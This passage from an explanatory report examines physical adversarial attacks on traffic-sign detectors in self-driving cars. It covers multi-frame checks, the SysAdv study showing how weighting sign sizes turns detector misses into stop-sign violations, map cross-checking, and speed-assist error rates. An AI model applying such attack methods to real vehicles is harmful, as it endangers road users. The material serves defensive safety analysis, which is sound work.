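| Four detections in a row | 99.8% | 0.2% |

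Requiring several detections therefore protects against false signs but makes real ones easier to hide. The contrast would be smaller in practice, because errors occur in consecutive frames. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) found that patch attacks on driving systems based on vision-language models typically lasted six to eight frames in a row, so a rule that waits for three to five frames to agree would not have stopped them.

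Earlier frames can also help reveal an attack. An approaching car should detect a sign more reliably as the sign gets larger, so a sign that disappears at close range is suspicious unless something is blocking the view. The infrared attack on YOLO11 would not trigger this check because it stopped working at close range, so the result would look like an ordinary late detection. *AD$^2$* (2026) trains a classifier to recognise inconsistencies between images from three overlapping cameras at two successive moments. An attack that changes one camera's image should stand out, but a printed sign may not, because it looks much the same to every camera that can see it.

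### Success per frame and risk per drive

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how often printed attacks would make a car run a stop sign. They filmed full-size altered signs from 45 metres down to 4 metres and recorded how often four detectors found them in each distance range. They then ran a driving simulator that randomly dropped stop-sign detections to match those rates and passed the remaining detections to a tracker, route planner and speed control.

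The published attacks made the detectors miss the sign in up to 71.2% of cases, averaged over distance. They caused no violations at 25, 30 or 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h), because the car always had the sign in its tracker before it had to start braking. At 30 mph the braking distance was about 15 metres, and under one attack YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. With Apollo's setting of R = 6, the chance that any given six frames would all be misses is 0.096⁶, or less than one in a million.

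The 71.2% figure is misleading because it is an average over nine distance ranges for YOLOv2, which never detected even the clean sign beyond 20 metres. The same calculation for the clean sign gives about 66%, so the attack added only about five percentage points.

Wang and colleagues then designed SysAdv, which changes the viewing conditions used in the search for a pattern. Earlier attacks weighted all sign sizes in pixels equally, but a camera on a moving car records far more frames in which the sign is small. At constant speed, driving from 40 to 35 metres away takes as long as driving from 10 to 5 metres, but the sign's image grows by 14% over the first stretch and by 100% over the second. The share of frames with a sign of size s is therefore proportional to 1/s², and SysAdv samples sizes accordingly. It also excludes distances at which the car could no longer stop and those at which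 the detector would miss even a clean sign.

| Detector | Average miss rate, original attack | Average miss rate, SysAdv | Violations, original attack | Violations, SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 0% at 25 mph | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 0% at 25 and 30 mph | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 0% at 25, 30 and 35 mph | 0% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

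The original attack caused no violations, even though its miss rate on YOLOv2 was higher than SysAdv's on YOLOv5. SysAdv caused violations in every run at 35 mph, so where the misses occur matters more than their number. Each violation rate comes from only ten simulated runs. The simulator also dropped detections at random, so it probably understates the effect of attacks that cause long unbroken sequences of misses.

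Storing earlier detections did not stop SysAdv either. The team tried three tracker settings, including one that kept a sign for 40 missed frames, and two braking strengths. At 35 mph, the average violation rate was 98%. A system cannot store a sign that it did not detect in time, and spatial memorisation has the same limit. A map avoids this limit because it can contain the sign before the camera captures it.

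### Checking the map

*Automatic Map Update Using Dashcam Videos* (2021) describes a system that compares the signs detected in video with those on a map. The system estimates each detected sign's position and searches the map for a sign of the same type within 20 metres, a distance that allows for position errors in both the map and the detection. It reports a detected sign with no match as new, and a mapped sign that it does not detect as removed.

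The developers built this to keep maps current, but the same comparison can also flag possible attacks. A hiding attack would look like a removed sign, and an appearing attack like a new one. If someone altered a stop sign so that the detector read it as a speed limit, the system would report a removed stop sign and a new speed limit sign in the same place, which roadworks would seldom cause.

In one test, the system correctly identified four removed signs and six that had stayed. It also missed a roadworks sign, and because the map did not contain that sign either, comparing the two did not reveal the error. Roadworks are the hardest case for maps in general. *Modular Traffic Sign Recognition applied to on-vehicle real-time visual detection* (2009) proposed combining maps with cameras because a map can supply the limit when another vehicle hides the sign, while only a camera can read a temporary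 limit. A system that always trusted the map would be safe from a forged sign but could drive through roadworks at the normal speed.

Maps can also omit permanent signs. In *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, Tesla warns that even its latest maps lack some stop signs, so the function relies heavily on the cameras. It also warns that the car may not stop for temporary stop signs at construction sites. According to the Tesla Model S manual, a separate function warns drivers who are about to run a stop sign, but only if the sign is already on the map. That function could help when a mapped sign is hidden, but not when a sign is too new to be on the map.

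*bAdvertisement* (2022), a paper on false signs in printed advertisements, suggests a shared database that drivers' cars keep up to date, which could shorten the delay in recording real sign changes. But if a false sign fools every car with the same detector, their reports could add it to the database too. The paper also considers QR codes on signs that would let a car confirm each sign's location and content, but notes that an attacker could defeat this by faking the car's GPS position.

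### How often cameras and maps are wrong without an attack

Cars already on sale show how reliable such a combination is. Since July 2024, new cars in the EU have had to include intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which displays the speed limit using cameras, maps or both. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, drove three cars just over 4,500 miles on ordinary roads. Auto Express reported the results in *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*.

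| Car | Correct, by distance driven | Correct when the limit changed |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

EU approval requires the speed limit reading to be correct for 90% of the distance driven, which all three cars achieved. But a car can be right for miles on a road with one limit and then miss the next change, just as a detector can do well in most frames and fail in the important ones. The Tesla had particular trouble with electronic signs and in the countryside, where its map data was weaker.

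These errors would make disagreement between camera and map an unreliable warning of tampering. If the two disagreed at one limit change in ten, about as often as the best car was wrong, nearly all the warnings would be false because attacks are so rare. Maps also lack the detail to settle some disagreements, because limits can depend on the weather, the time of day or the type of vehicle.

Some wrong readings can be caught without a second source. All three cars displayed limits that do not exist in the UK, such as 15 and 100 mph. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) quotes a Thatcham engineer who recommends filtering these out. The same filter would reject a 30 mph sign changed to 80, but not one changed to 50.

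### What a vehicle can do with a flag

The right response depends on which source reports the stricter rule. A cautious system might behave as follows.

| Camera | Map | Harmless explanation | Possible attack | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stop sign | Stop sign | A lorry blocks the view, or the sign has gone | Hiding | Slow down and prepare to stop |
| Stop sign | No stop sign | New or temporary sign | Appearing | Slow gently and look for a junction |
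| Limit of 80 | Limit of 30 | The limit has changed | Misreading | Keep to 30 until another sign confirms 80 |
| Limit of 30 | Limit of 80 | Roadworks | Misreading or appearing | Slow gently to 30 and alert the driver |

When sources disagree, following the stricter one limits the harm from a hidden or misread sign, but it also lets anyone with a convincing false sign slow traffic. A car that reads a 5 km/h limit on a motorway should therefore check the reading rather than brake hard.

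There is little evidence that such responses improve safety. Tesla's documentation describes a production system that slows for every traffic light it detects, including green ones, and usually stops unless the driver confirms that it should continue. At a stop sign, the driver cannot confirm until the car has stopped. Tesla warns that false detections can slow the car unexpectedly and that stopping at a green light may cause a collision, but it gives no rates for either. Thatcham's testers warn that a misread speed limit can cause harsh braking or acceleration if the car's cruise control follows it.

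There is better evidence for falling back on the map, though mostly in ordinary driving. *Digital Map Quality Assessment Framework for In-Vehicle Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) Systems* (van der Laan, de Laine and Leonard, 2025), an industry guideline, describes cameras and maps as complementary sources that a car can combine. Thatcham's results measure how well such systems display the speed limit, but not how well the map alone would work when someone has tampered with a sign.

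Alerting the driver is the mildest option. According to a text from the Council of the European Union, the EU rules already let manufacturers choose between warning a speeding driver and controlling the car's speed. Drivers may prefer the warning. IIHS's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026), a draft from an American insurers' safety institute, cites a survey in which only about half of drivers would accept a system that slowed the car. That survey was about speeding, though, and drivers would be less familiar with warnings about suspect signs. Too many false warnings could also lead drivers to switch the system off, as Thatcham's engineers say they already do with speed assistance because of its errors.

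An alert may also come too late. In the Qualcomm road test, the networks disagreed when the car was 25 metres from the sign. Hard braking from 50 km/h would take about 14 metres, leaving the driver 0.8 seconds to notice the warning and react. Automatic braking could still work at that distance. A map that contains the sign could prompt the car to slow much earlier.
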